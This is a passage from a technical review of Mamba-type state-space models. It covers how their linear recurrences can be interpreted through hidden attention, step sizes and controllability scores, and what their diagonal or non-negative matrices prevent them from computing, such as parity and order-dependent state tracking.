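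DynaBase's simple rule can produce forecasts competitive with those of far larger models, but this does not prove that DynaMix works the same way. The rule itself contains little information about the system behind the data, because most of that information stays in the stored sample. Training the model to minimise next-step error often led to mere copying, whereas training it to match the shape of the attractor allowed it to reproduce chaos.

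These tests involve small systems, and it is unclear how far their results apply to large networks. Researchers have begun to use almost-linear RNNs more widely, for instance on the Lorenz-96 system in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026). Even small networks can be hard to understand. The forum post *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* explains a ten-parameter ReLU network through its linear pieces, but as its title indicates, some models with fewer than 1,500 parameters remain uninterpreted.

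Brenner and Koppe caution that the mechanisms they found may mix in more complicated ways in language tasks. They also point out that many modern sequence models put their nonlinearity between layers instead of inside the recurrence. In those models, the fixed points and eigenvalues of the recurrence are less clearly connected to what the whole model computes.

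## What the equations of Mamba-type models show

The recurrence in a deep state-space layer is linear, so one can solve the layer's state equation exactly by hand, even in a language model with billions of parameters. However, the solution covers only one component of a large nonlinear network.

### From fixed matrices to input-dependent ones

S4, the 2021 design that started this line of work, begins with a linear differential equation:

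dx/dt = A·x + B·u

y = C·x

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, give the usual conversion into steps of length Δ, which holds the input constant during each step:

x(t) = Ā·x(t−1) + B̄·u(t)

Ā = exp(Δ·A)

B̄ = A⁻¹·(Ā − I)·B

Here an exponential turns a differential equation into an update, the reverse of the conversion for piecewise-linear networks, which used a logarithm. The exponential always exists, so every S4 layer has a well-defined flow.

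Because the matrices never change, the effect of an input depends only on how long ago it arrived. The layer multiplies the latest input by C·B̄, the one before it by C·Ā·B̄, the one before that by C·Ā²·B̄, and so on. For the 0.9 memory with B̄ = C = 1, these factors are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. This list of factors, called the convolution kernel, completely describes what the layer does to a channel of input. An engineer can read it as a filter, for example one that passes slow changes and suppresses fast ones.

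S5, from 2022, makes A diagonal with complex entries. As Soydan, Bessa and colleagues (2026) explain in *TIDES*, the real part of an entry sets how fast a memory decays and the imaginary part sets how fast it oscillates. An entry of −0.1 + 0.5i describes a memory that decays with a time constant of 10 and completes a cycle every 12.6 units of time. The step in S5 is the actual time between two observations, multiplied by a learned scale for each entry. Doubling that time therefore has the same effect as following the flow for twice as long.

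Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, computes the step and the two projections from the current input. For channel i, leaving out a direct connection from input to output, its equations are:

Δ(t) = softplus(w·u(t) + b)

B(t) = W_B·u(t)

C(t) = W_C·u(t)

x(t) = exp(Δ(t)·A)·x(t−1) + Δ(t)·B(t)·uᵢ(t)

y(t) = C(t)·x(t)

Here u(t) contains all the channels of the current token (a word or part of a word), and each channel has its own state, step and matrix A. The softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), keeps the step positive. A is diagonal with negative entries, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. Mamba-2 uses one decay rate and one step for a group of channels, called a head. Mamba-3 also makes the decay rates depend on the input and allows complex states.

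Soydan and colleagues point out that the original description of Mamba gives the S4 formula for B̄, but Mamba's code uses Δ(t)·B(t). With a decay rate of 1 and a step of 3, the formula multiplies B by 0.95 and the code multiplies it by 3. An analyst who works from the published formula would therefore describe a different model from the one the code implements.

A Mamba layer has no single kernel, because each token changes the matrices. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) notes that this violates many assumptions behind standard signal-processing analysis and makes Mamba harder to interpret than S4.

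### Hidden attention

For a given text, one can still write every output of the layer as a weighted sum of the inputs so far. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, do this by substituting the state equation into itself until only inputs remain:

y(t) = α(t,1)·u(1) + α(t,2)·u(2) + … + α(t,t)·u(t)

α(t,s) = C(t)·exp(A·(Δ(s+1) + … + Δ(t)))·Δ(s)·B(s)

These weights are called hidden attention, after the attention weights that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes for each pair of tokens. The factor Δ(s)·B(s) determines what token s writes into the state, the exponential is the fraction of it that remains at token t, and C(t) determines what token t reads from the state. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) derives the same kind of sum for Mamba-2.

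Take a layer with one state, a decay rate of 1 and B = C = 1, and let three tokens have steps of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. If we replace the second token with one whose step is 3, the weights in the third output change as follows:

| Step of the second token | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 2.71 | 0.10 |

The new token adds a large contribution to the state and erases most of the first token's, although the first and third tokens are the same as before. An analyst can read this off the equations, and the weighted sum reproduces the layer's output exactly.

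In a Mamba model, each state in each channel has its own attention matrix, so a small vision model with 384 channels and 16 states per channel has 6,144 matrices per layer, compared with three in the comparable transformer. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, the weights in these matrices can be negative and need not add up to 1. To draw one map per layer, Ali and colleagues average over the channels, which can make positive and negative weights cancel.

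Ali and colleagues tested these maps on image classifiers by masking patches in order of importance and measuring the remaining accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important patches are masked first. Mamba's raw weights did better on this test, with an average accuracy of 17.3% against 20.7% for the transformer's. Accuracy should stay high when the least important patches are masked first, and here the transformer did better, with 40.8% against 34.0%. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would explain both results. They also used the maps to separate objects from their background. Mamba's exact raw weights classified 67.6% of pixels correctly, and adding gradients, a general post-hoc method, raised this to 74.7%.

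### What the weighted sum leaves out

The hidden-attention weights depend on the input, so we cannot use them to predict how changing a token affects the output. For example, if a layer receives a single number u and computes its step, B and C from u with weights of 1, its output is softplus(u)·u³. At u = 1 the hidden-attention weight is 1.31, which gives an output of 1.31. But a small increase in u raises the output by about 4.67 times that increase, because it also changes the step and both projections. The weight describes how the layer formed its output for this input, and has to be recomputed for a different one.

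The rest of a Mamba block makes the hidden-attention weights still harder to interpret. Before the state equation, a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens and a nonlinear function transforms the result, so u(s) already contains information from tokens before s. After the state equation, the block multiplies the output by a gate computed from the input, so a large hidden-attention weight has little effect where the gate is near zero. The block then mixes the channels, adds the result to its own input and normalises the sum. The smallest public Mamba model stacks 24 such layers. Each layer's weighted sum is faithful to its own state equation, but multiplying the maps of successive layers, as some attribution methods do, only approximates the whole network.

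As in other linear state-space models, the outputs do not fully determine the individual states. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, use this freedom to remove parameters from a simplified version of Mamba. They rescale each state so that all the input weights become 1. In a Mamba-2 head, all the states decay at the same rate, so any invertible mixture of them also fits the same form of equation.

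### Why Mamba's step size is not time

A memory with a decay rate of 1 keeps 90% of its value over a step of 0.1 and 5% over a step of 3. In S5, these steps would correspond to a short and a long gap between observations. In Mamba, they can belong to two neighbouring tokens, because each token determines its own step. The step is 0.1 when w·u(t) + b is −2.25, and 3 when it is 2.95.

The equations themselves suggest a better name for the step. Since exp(−softplus(z)) = 1/(1 + eᶻ), a state with decay rate 1, B = 1 and the S4 formula for B̄ follows

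x(t) = (1 − α)·x(t−1) + α·u(t)

with α = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the leaky unit from the background section with a leak rate that depends on the input, or in other words a gate. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) accordingly interprets the step as an input gate and the decay factor as a forget gate. Calling Δ a duration adds nothing to this account unless something outside the model fixes its unit.

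Unlike a GRU's gate, the gate in a Mamba-type model does not depend on the layer's own state, which keeps the recurrence linear once the inputs are known. Zattra and colleagues illustrate the resulting limitation with the number 111.11, in which the token "1" needs different treatment before and after the decimal point. A single state equation cannot make its step depend on that context, but in a full model the convolution and the layers below can supply some of it.

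The gate equation does give a useful condition for long memory. *Sessa* (2026) shows that the influence of an earlier token depends on the sum of the step sizes since then. If the step sizes average 0.1 and the decay rate is 1, a token keeps exp(−10), or about 0.005%, of its influence after 100 tokens. For the influence to last longer, the step sizes must stay close to zero throughout, or the state must have a lower decay rate. An analyst can check this condition directly for any text.

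Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) nevertheless treat the step as a kind of processing time in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*. They averaged it over the channels of each layer and compared it with how long 181 people spent on each word of ten stories. In the best layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the step explained 22% of the variation in reading time. Surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a language model, explained 21%. But word length, frequency and position together explained about 49%, and adding the step raised this to at most 51%. In a second dataset, based on eye movements, the step alone explained at most about 4%.

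In many layers the step was largest at the start of a sentence, where one would expect a gate to clear old material. In the small model, the two layers that predicted reading times best had steps that did not peak at sentence starts, and more of their decay factors were near 0.5 than in other layers, where most were near zero. Disabling either layer's state equation badly damaged the model's ability to repeat a six-digit number from the start of a long text. Disabling some other layers did too, so these two need not be specialised memory layers. Yamamoto and colleagues say they have no principled explanation for why the step predicts reading times. The correlation does not make the step a duration, since computing a state takes the same number of operations whether its step is 0.1 or 3.

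### Separating the clock from the gate

The difference between a gate and a clock affects accuracy when observations arrive at irregular times. Soydan and colleagues built a small test of this called Fading Flash. Each sequence describes a row of 40 detectors with two to four flashes of light. The glow from a flash fades along the row at a rate of 1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the zone. It fades for a time Δ between one position and the next, so the correct calculation multiplies it by exp(−rate·Δ) at each step. Δ is constant within a sequence. The model receives the flashes and zones and has to predict the glow.

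Δ lay between 0.5 and 1.5 during training and ranged from 0.1 to 2 in the tests. An S5-type model uses Δ directly in its state equation, so its error hardly depended on Δ, but its fixed decay rates could not change between zones. The Mamba surrogate, a bare state equation with input-dependent step and projections, received Δ as one more input. It fitted the training range well, but outside that range its decay rates drifted from the correct ones.

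For example, suppose the true decay rate is 1, so the model's step, softplus(w·Δ + b), should equal Δ. If w and b are chosen to make the step exact at Δ = 0.5 and 1.5, it is 0.92 at Δ = 1, which is close. But at Δ = 0.1 it is 0.29, so the memory keeps 75% of its value instead of 90%, as if the decay rate were 2.9. This happens because the softplus curve flattens out at small values, and training doesn't penalise the error because Δ = 0.1 is outside the training range.

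The repair, TIDES, moves the dependence on the input from the step to the decay rate:

x(t) = exp(λ(t)·Δ)·x(t−1) + B̄(t)·u(t)

In TIDES, the real part of λ(t) is computed from the current input, and Δ is the measured time gap. B and C still depend on the input, and the oscillation frequencies stay fixed. In the flash test, the learned rates settled at the three true values. At Δ = 0.1, the relative error was 6.6% for TIDES, 141% for Mamba-3 and 154% for Mamba-2. Always predicting the average glow would give an error of 100%. Each flash model was trained only once, but the difference in error is very large.

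Soydan and colleagues trained models on recordings of worm movement with a random half of the observations missing. When they removed 90% of the observations in the test, the accuracy of the Mamba models fell from about 70% to between 40% and 60%, while TIDES stayed at around 74% (averages of three runs). The change also improved interpretability, because 1/rate in the flash model is a time constant in real units. The full TIDES models stack several layers and normalise the computed rates, and a rate in one layer need not correspond to anything in the data. Soydan and colleagues did not test TIDES on language, where there is no physical time between tokens for Δ to represent.

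### Controllability and observability

Control theory offers two more ways to interpret a state equation. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring its state to any value. It is observable if what the state was can be determined from its outputs. Suppose a linear system has an n-dimensional state and fixed matrices, with A multiplying the state in the update and B multiplying the input. The system is controllable if the columns B, A·B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹·B span all n dimensions.

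If two separate memories have factors 0.9 and 0.5 and both receive the input with weight 1, the columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5). These point in different directions, so two well-chosen inputs can give the memories any pair of values. If both factors were 0.9, the second column would be (0.9, 0.9), and the inputs could only change both memories by the same amount. A memory with a readout weight of zero is not observable, even if it is controllable.

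Mamba's matrices change with the input, so this test does not apply directly. Mabrok and Zafari instead define an influence score in *X-VMamba*. Their first version measured how strongly each image patch affected the final state. The resulting heat maps were brightest in the corners of the image, where the model's scanning paths start and end. Mabrok and Zafari recognised this as an artefact. Each step multiplies the state by factors below 1, so early patches always seem unimportant. But a vision model of this kind classifies an image from the average of all its outputs, so they replaced the final state with the sum of a patch's effects on every output from its own position onwards:

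score(s) = |α(s,s)| + |α(s+1,s)| + … + |α(L,s)|

L is the sequence length. For a single channel, the terms are the absolute values of the hidden-attention weights for token s, so the controllability view and the attention view use the same numbers. In the three-token example, the first token's score is 2.72 when the second token's step is 0.1, and 1.09 when that step is 3.

The explanation here comes entirely from the state-space form. Mabrok and Zafari go too far in calling the method faithful by construction, because the score treats the step and projections as constants. In the earlier example, it would give 1.31, while the true sensitivity is 4.67. The score also covers only the computation up to the output of the state equation. Mabrok and Zafari object to attention maps because later layers may cancel a large weight, and the same objection applies to their score.

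*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) applies the score to three Mamba language models. Its listed algorithm takes absolute values before summing over the states, so two states that cancel in the output both add to the score. The algorithm also leaves out the step size when it measures how strongly a token writes into the state, so in the three-token example, a token with a step of 3 would get the same direct influence as one with a step of 0.1.

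The average score in the last third of the layers was 6 to 11 times that in the first third, which Mabrok and Zafari take as evidence that late layers do the demanding work. But the gates and mixing matrices after the state equation could cancel this difference in scale. In one model, prompts scored 282 on average when the critical information came last and 254 when it came first. Mabrok and Zafari advise users to put important instructions last, but they did not measure whether the model followed those instructions better. The abstract and the results section are inconsistent about whether content words had more influence than function words in one model or all three. Without a test that removes high-scoring tokens and measures the effect on the output, the score is only a plausible summary of the equations.

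### Bottlenecks and steering

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did intervene on a model, a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters. They first applied stochastic parameter decomposition, a general method that splits a network's weights into sparsely used parts. Ablating layer 20 changed the model's predictions by 813 on a standard measure of difference between probability distributions, compared with 1 for the layers on either side. A finer decomposition traced much of this effect to b, the constant in the equation for the step size. The general method located this parameter, and the state equation suggested its role, since b sets the layer's usual rate of forgetting.

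They then looked for directions in the layer's activity that vary strongly with the step-size updates, using hidden attention to weight the states. This picked out 668 of 768 candidates, of which they multiplied 435 by 5 and 155 by 2, choosing the factors by trial on a general text collection. The amplified directions make up 77% of the candidates, so it is hard to call them a narrow bottleneck.

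Amplification raised average accuracy from 72.6% to 78.3% on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, and from 52.0% to 60.9% on Long Range Arena. Across seven models and six benchmarks, Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27%. Their evidence on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval is inconsistent. They report their largest gain there, 17.5%, but their table of control experiments lists 72.5% accuracy for both the original and the steered model. In the same table, accuracy fell to between 59% and 69% when they steered other layers, and to 67% when they steered random directions in layer 20. These controls show that the choice of target matters, but not that steering the right target improves accuracy on IFEval.

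Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, to check their diagnosis, and it did better on long texts. It combines seven changes, including several timescales and a form of sparse attention. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which one helped, or whether it helped by removing the bottleneck.

### Circuits in Mamba and in transformers

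A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable part of a network's computation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers developed many of the techniques for finding circuits specifically for transformers. Much of the work on Mamba adapts them. For instance, *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts a method that blocks attention between chosen tokens to see how factual information moves between them. Yamamoto and colleagues report that this study and an earlier one both found that this information moves from the subject of a sentence to its last token mainly in the later intermediate layers. The evidence in such work comes from the intervention, though the state-space form can help by providing token-to-token weights to block.

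Comparisons between Mamba and transformers are easy to get wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, a general tool for splitting a model's activity into separate features, and counted the features that respond to particular market conditions. It found 115 in Mamba and 20 in a transformer, out of 1,024 each. The paper withdraws its earlier counts of 283 and 170, which came from autoencoders of different sizes. Having more of these features did not help Mamba classify market conditions, since both models performed at chance on an independent label.

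In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) ran the most careful test of step size as a guide to circuits. They studied tokens that mark boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line, and found that these tokens produce unusually large steps in certain parts of the network. They also asked whether those parts are the ones that matter for predicting the words that follow.

In the original Mamba, where every channel has its own step, the channels that respond specifically to the start of a text seem to help predict its first tokens. Shutting their gates raised the prediction loss on the first eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than shutting the gates of the same number of random channels. An increase of one nat means that the model assigns the correct token a probability about 2.7 times lower on average. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the difference was 2.13 nats.

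In Mamba-2, suppressing the output of the selected heads also raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The model had found a fact planted in a long text 30 times out of 30, and with these heads suppressed it never did. But changing the input-dependent part of the step in the same heads altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats. The heads with large steps were important, but their importance for these predictions hardly depended on those steps. Jiang and Zhang also found a second set of heads with at least as large an effect that shared only 13 of the first set's 254 heads, so an analyst who started from either set could have presented it as the circuit.

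Jiang and Zhang ran similar tests on Pythia, a family of transformers. Its attention heads also responded selectively to the start of a text, but Pythia showed no comparable overlap among several sets of heads. They suggest that the overlap arises because all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one step, so each head has to handle several kinds of boundary token. Grouping channels at random gave results consistent with this explanation. A stronger test would be to train two models that differ only in whether the channels in a head share a step, and repeat the interventions on both.

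## What linear state equations cannot compute

The formula that makes a Mamba layer easy to analyse also limits what the layer can compute. It rules out some very simple tasks that ordinary nonlinear recurrent networks can learn.

### A sign that cannot change

Parity is the task of reporting whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. A memory of one number is enough. Let the state start at 1 and change sign at every 1:

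x(t) = a(u(t))·x(t−1), with a(0) = 1 and a(1) = −1

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes through −1, −1, 1 and −1. At every step, its sign shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd (negative) or even (positive), however long the string.

Mamba cannot learn this rule because it multiplies each state by exp(Δ(t)·A). The step Δ(t) is positive and A is negative, so this factor always lies between 0 and 1. A unit with the factor −0.9 could not be converted for the same reason. An update derived from a linear differential equation in one real variable cannot multiply the state by a negative number.

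Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn prove in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) that stacking more such layers does not help. Their theorem covers every model of this kind whose factors are all zero or positive, and the proof uses a string of ones. On this input, a layer repeats the same update at every step. With the update x(t) = 0.9·x(t−1) + 1, for example, a state that starts at 0 climbs towards 10. A readout that works to three decimals receives 10.000 from the 94th step on, so its output is the same for 1,000 ones as for 1,001. With a factor of 1, the state would keep growing, but the normalisation after the state equation rescales it, so the result settles too. The next layer therefore also receives an input that eventually becomes constant, and the same argument applies to it.

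In principle, the state could count the ones, and the readout could output whether the count is odd or even. Mamba-type models can count, for instance to check whether brackets balance. But the count needs more digits as the string grows, and the readout's output would have to switch each time the count increases by one, which the usual nonlinear functions can do only over a limited range.

The theorem applies when numbers have a fixed number of binary places after the point, one model must handle strings of every length, and the model reads each string in a single pass. It would not apply to a language model that wrote out the running parity after each bit, because that model would only have to combine the last value it wrote with the next bit.

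Sarrof and colleagues also show that the finite-state tasks these models can perform at any length are exactly the "star-free" ones, which never require counting in a repeating cycle. One example is recalling the most recently written bit after any number of distractions. The researchers trained Mamba on 18 finite-state tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 100. It learned all 11 star-free tasks and did poorly on the other seven, while LSTMs learned all 18. An algorithm can decide whether a task is star-free, so the state-space form lets an analyst predict these failures before anyone trains the model.

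### Counting in threes

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) extends the parity result to layers whose matrices mix the states. Under the same conditions, computing parity requires at least one layer whose matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue for some input.

A negative eigenvalue is enough for parity but not for counting modulo 3. On a string of ones, a real factor makes the state settle, grow or alternate between two values, and three remainders need three distinguishable states. A rotation by 120 degrees provides them:

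(1, 0) → (−0.5, 0.87) → (−0.5, −0.87) → (1, 0)

Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number other than a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, either in a single matrix or in a product of several. Stacked layers can count modulo a power of two without complex eigenvalues. For example, one layer can change sign at every 1 in the input and the next can change sign whenever the first returns to its starting value, so together they count modulo 4.

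A network can also make a rotation by applying two reflections in a row. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, uses the matrix I − β·k·kᵀ, where k is a unit vector that depends on the input. This matrix scales the state's component along k by 1 − β and leaves perpendicular components unchanged. When β is 2, it is a reflection, which can, for example, swap two entries of the state. The standard DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it cannot solve parity either. If β can go up to 2 and each step multiplies enough of these matrices together, a network can perform any finite-state task, though the construction may need a number of layers that grows exponentially with the number of states.

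### Both properties in the same layer

S4D, a simplified version of S4, can have negative or complex eigenvalues but applies the same matrix to every input. Mamba's factors vary with the input but cannot be negative. Combining both kinds of layer in one model is not enough to compute parity for arbitrary strings, though it works for strings of ones, where a fixed factor of −1 correctly changes the sign at every step.

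Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025), in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, prove that combining a Mamba layer with a layer that has a fixed factor of −1 still cannot compute parity once the string contains zeros. In the string 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the fixed factor also changes the sign at the zeros, so the state returns to its starting value after every pair, although the parity has changed. In the Mamba layer, the two updates of each pair combine into one update with a positive factor, and the state settles as before. A fixed layer that rotated the state by a quarter turn per symbol would work for this string, but not for one with longer runs of zeros.

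The proof covers diagonal models and leaves out normalisation. In an experiment, S4D, Mamba and a combination of the two all reached at least 99.7% training accuracy on eight-bit strings. On longer strings of up to 10,000 bits, all three scored 50%, no better than guessing. An ordinary recurrent network scored 100% on both.

### The circuit argument

Many situations are harder to track than parity because the order of events matters. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. If someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, the ball ends up in place 3. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in place 2. A diagonal state equation multiplies each component of the state by a series of numbers, whose product is the same in any order. This alone does not prove that models built from such equations cannot track order, because inputs also enter the state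 at different times, and several layers with nonlinear functions between them can recover some information about order.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a more general argument based on circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and gates that can check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. In NC¹, each gate has a limited number of inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

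In the sum behind the hidden-attention formula, each input is multiplied by the product of all later matrices. In S4, this product is a power of one fixed matrix. In Mamba, the matrices are diagonal, so computing the product only requires multiplying ordinary numbers separately for each state coordinate. TC⁰ circuits can compute these powers, products and sums, and stacking a fixed number of layers increases circuit depth only by a constant factor. S4 and Mamba therefore cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰.

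David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Merrill and colleagues showed that no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as complexity theorists widely believed at the time. This holds even if numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. An ordinary recurrent network can do it with one layer. Following a chess game is just as hard when each move is given only as a starting square and a target square.

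Despite their recurrence, S4 and Mamba are limited to problems in TC⁰, as transformers are. Parity is in TC⁰, so a separate proof was needed to show that these models cannot compute it. Allowing negative factors in Mamba lets it solve parity, but its matrix remains diagonal, so the TC⁰ limit still applies.

Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction on three sets of 60 operations. The order of operations matters in two of the sets. Ordinary recurrent networks learned all three with one layer at every sequence length tested. S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers for longer sequences whenever order mattered. This included one set that TC⁰ circuits can handle, so trained models also fail on easier problems than the theorem covers.

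A linear state equation can exceed the TC⁰ limit if each input selects a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. A model of this kind also learned all three tasks with one layer. The limit therefore comes from the diagonal or fixed matrices, which also make these layers efficient to compute and easy to interpret.

### What the universality theorem assumes

*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (Orvieto, De and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these limits. It proves that a single diagonal linear recurrence, followed by a feedforward network with one hidden layer, can approximate any sufficiently regular rule for turning an input sequence into an output sequence.

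In their construction, the recurrence stores the whole input and the feedforward network computes the answer from it. Two memories with the factors 0.9 and 0.5 can store two inputs:

x₁ = 0.9·u(1) + u(2)

x₂ = 0.5·u(1) + u(2)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives u(1) = 2.5·(x₁ − x₂), and u(2) follows. In the same way, N memories with different factors can store N numbers.

The theorem fixes the maximum length in advance and assumes bounded inputs, exact arithmetic and a rule that does not oscillate too quickly. In the worst case, the state needs one entry for every number in the input sequence, and the feedforward network must also grow with the sequence's length. This is consistent with the parity theorem because a model could store 40 bits and compute their parity, but longer strings would eventually require a larger model.

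Exact arithmetic is also a strong assumption. After 100 steps, a memory with the factor 0.9 retains about 0.00003 of an input, so recovering that input greatly magnifies any rounding error. Orvieto and colleagues show that complex eigenvalues with absolute values close to 1 make storage much easier. These memories barely fade and differ mainly in how fast they rotate.

In this construction, the feedforward network does all the nonlinear computation, so an analyst could describe the recurrence completely and still know only how the model stores its input. Trained models may not divide the computation this way, but the form of the state equation allows it.

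### Negative factors and complex states

Grazzi and colleagues repair Mamba by replacing each factor s with 2s − 1, which extends the range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. For DeltaNet, they double β. Neither change requires any noticeable extra computation. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, instead give the state an imaginary part:

dx/dt = (A(t) + i·θ(t))·x + B(t)·u(t)

Over a step Δ, this equation shrinks the state by exp(Δ·A) and rotates it by the angle Δ·θ. Since θ depends on the current token, a 1 can rotate the state by 180 degrees for parity, or by 120 degrees for counting modulo 3, and a 0 can leave the state's angle unchanged. Rotating the input and output projections instead of the state gives the same outputs with little extra computation.

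Both groups trained models on short strings and tested them on longer ones. In these scores, 100 is perfect and 0 is random guessing:

| Model | Tested by | Parity | Modular arithmetic | With brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Grazzi and colleagues | 0.0 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Mamba, negative factors | Grazzi and colleagues | 100.0 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| DeltaNet | Grazzi and colleagues | 1.7 | 31.4 | 19.4 |
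| DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | Grazzi and colleagues | 100.0 | 97.1 | 26.0 |
| Mamba-2 | Lahoti and colleagues | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | Lahoti and colleagues | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 | Lahoti and colleagues | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | Lahoti and colleagues | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

The pattern fits the theory. Negative factors are enough for parity, but modular arithmetic also needs rotations, which a diagonal real matrix cannot produce. Without its rotation, Mamba-3 cannot do modular arithmetic at all.

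The benefit for language is less clear. Grazzi and colleagues trained only DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters. Training was stable, and the version with negative eigenvalues predicted code and mathematics better, but it averaged 52.4% on standard language tasks, against 53.1% for the original. For Mamba, tested at 370 million parameters, the average rose from 47.3% to 48.2% with negative eigenvalues, but predictions of code, mathematics and other text became worse.

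Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 56.4% on a similar set of tasks, compared with 55.7% for Mamba-2 and 55.4% for a transformer. A variant that does more computation per step reached 57.6%. Mamba-3 also changes how inputs enter the state, among other things, so these scores do not show that the rotation itself helps with language.

The repairs differ in how much of the continuous-time interpretation they keep. In the modified Mamba, a negative factor has no real decay rate, and even a positive factor no longer has the rate given by Δ·A. For example, if s is 0.9, the factor is 0.8, and the time constant is 4.5 steps instead of 9.5. DeltaNet was not derived from a differential equation, and at β = 2 its matrix is a reflection, which no smooth flow in the same space can reproduce.

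Mamba-3 keeps a differential equation. Its state moves from 1 to −1 by way of a second variable, as in the converted unit with the factor −0.9, but in Mamba-3 that variable is part of the model's own state.

In Mamba-3, as in the original Mamba, Δ is not a measured time, and the speed of rotation is as ambiguous as in a converted network. Mamba-3 also updates its state using a learned weighting of the current and previous tokens. If the weight stayed close to one half, this update would approximate the differential equation more accurately than Mamba-2's method, but Lahoti and colleagues found that the model performed better without this constraint. The trained update may therefore approximate the differential equation poorly.

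The rotations should not remove the circuit limit either, because each acts in its own fixed plane, so they can be applied in any order with the same result, just as ordinary numbers can be multiplied in any order. Lahoti and colleagues mainly target state-tracking tasks within TC⁰.

### Training nonlinear networks in parallel

Designers accepted these limits largely because linear recurrences are fast to train. Two linear steps in a row, with factors a₁ and a₂ and inputs b₁ and b₂, amount to one linear step:

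x → a₂·a₁·x + a₂·b₁ + b₂

A computer can merge neighbouring linear steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 steps. Steps with a hyperbolic tangent do not merge into anything simpler, so the usual method computes them one after another.

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) use Newton's method to compute the states of a nonlinear recurrent network in parallel, building on earlier work with smaller models. They start with a guess for all the states of a sequence at once. They then linearise the network around each guessed state, which gives a linear recurrence that can be solved in parallel. The solution is a better guess, and they repeat the procedure until the states satisfy the original nonlinear equations. Linearisation is only a means of calculation here, and the converged states are the nonlinear network's own trajectory.

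In the worst case, the parallel method needs as many iterations as the sequence has steps, which would make it slower than computing the steps in order. Three iterations were enough for the networks that Danieli and colleagues used, though they had to simplify the GRU and the LSTM because multiplying full Jacobians would take too much computation. The method was up to 665 times faster than sequential computation and allowed them to train nonlinear recurrent networks with 7 billion parameters. These networks predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size.

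This weakens the practical case for linearity, because designers no longer have to give up nonlinear recurrence to train a large model. Analysts of a nonlinear model would have to return to fixed points and local linearisation, although Newton's method already computes the Jacobians at the states the network visits.

Theory still gives linear networks an advantage in speed. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that circuits only slightly deeper than those for transformers can simulate any linear recurrent network, including DeltaNet. Nonlinear networks can solve harder problems, but the best circuits known at the time for those problems had a depth that grows with the square of the logarithm of the sequence length. For sequences of 64,000 to a million tokens, this is 16 to 20 times as many successive steps as logarithmic depth requires. Newton's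 method has the same squared-logarithm running time when the network's dynamics are predictable, but it would probably need many more iterations in a chaotic network.

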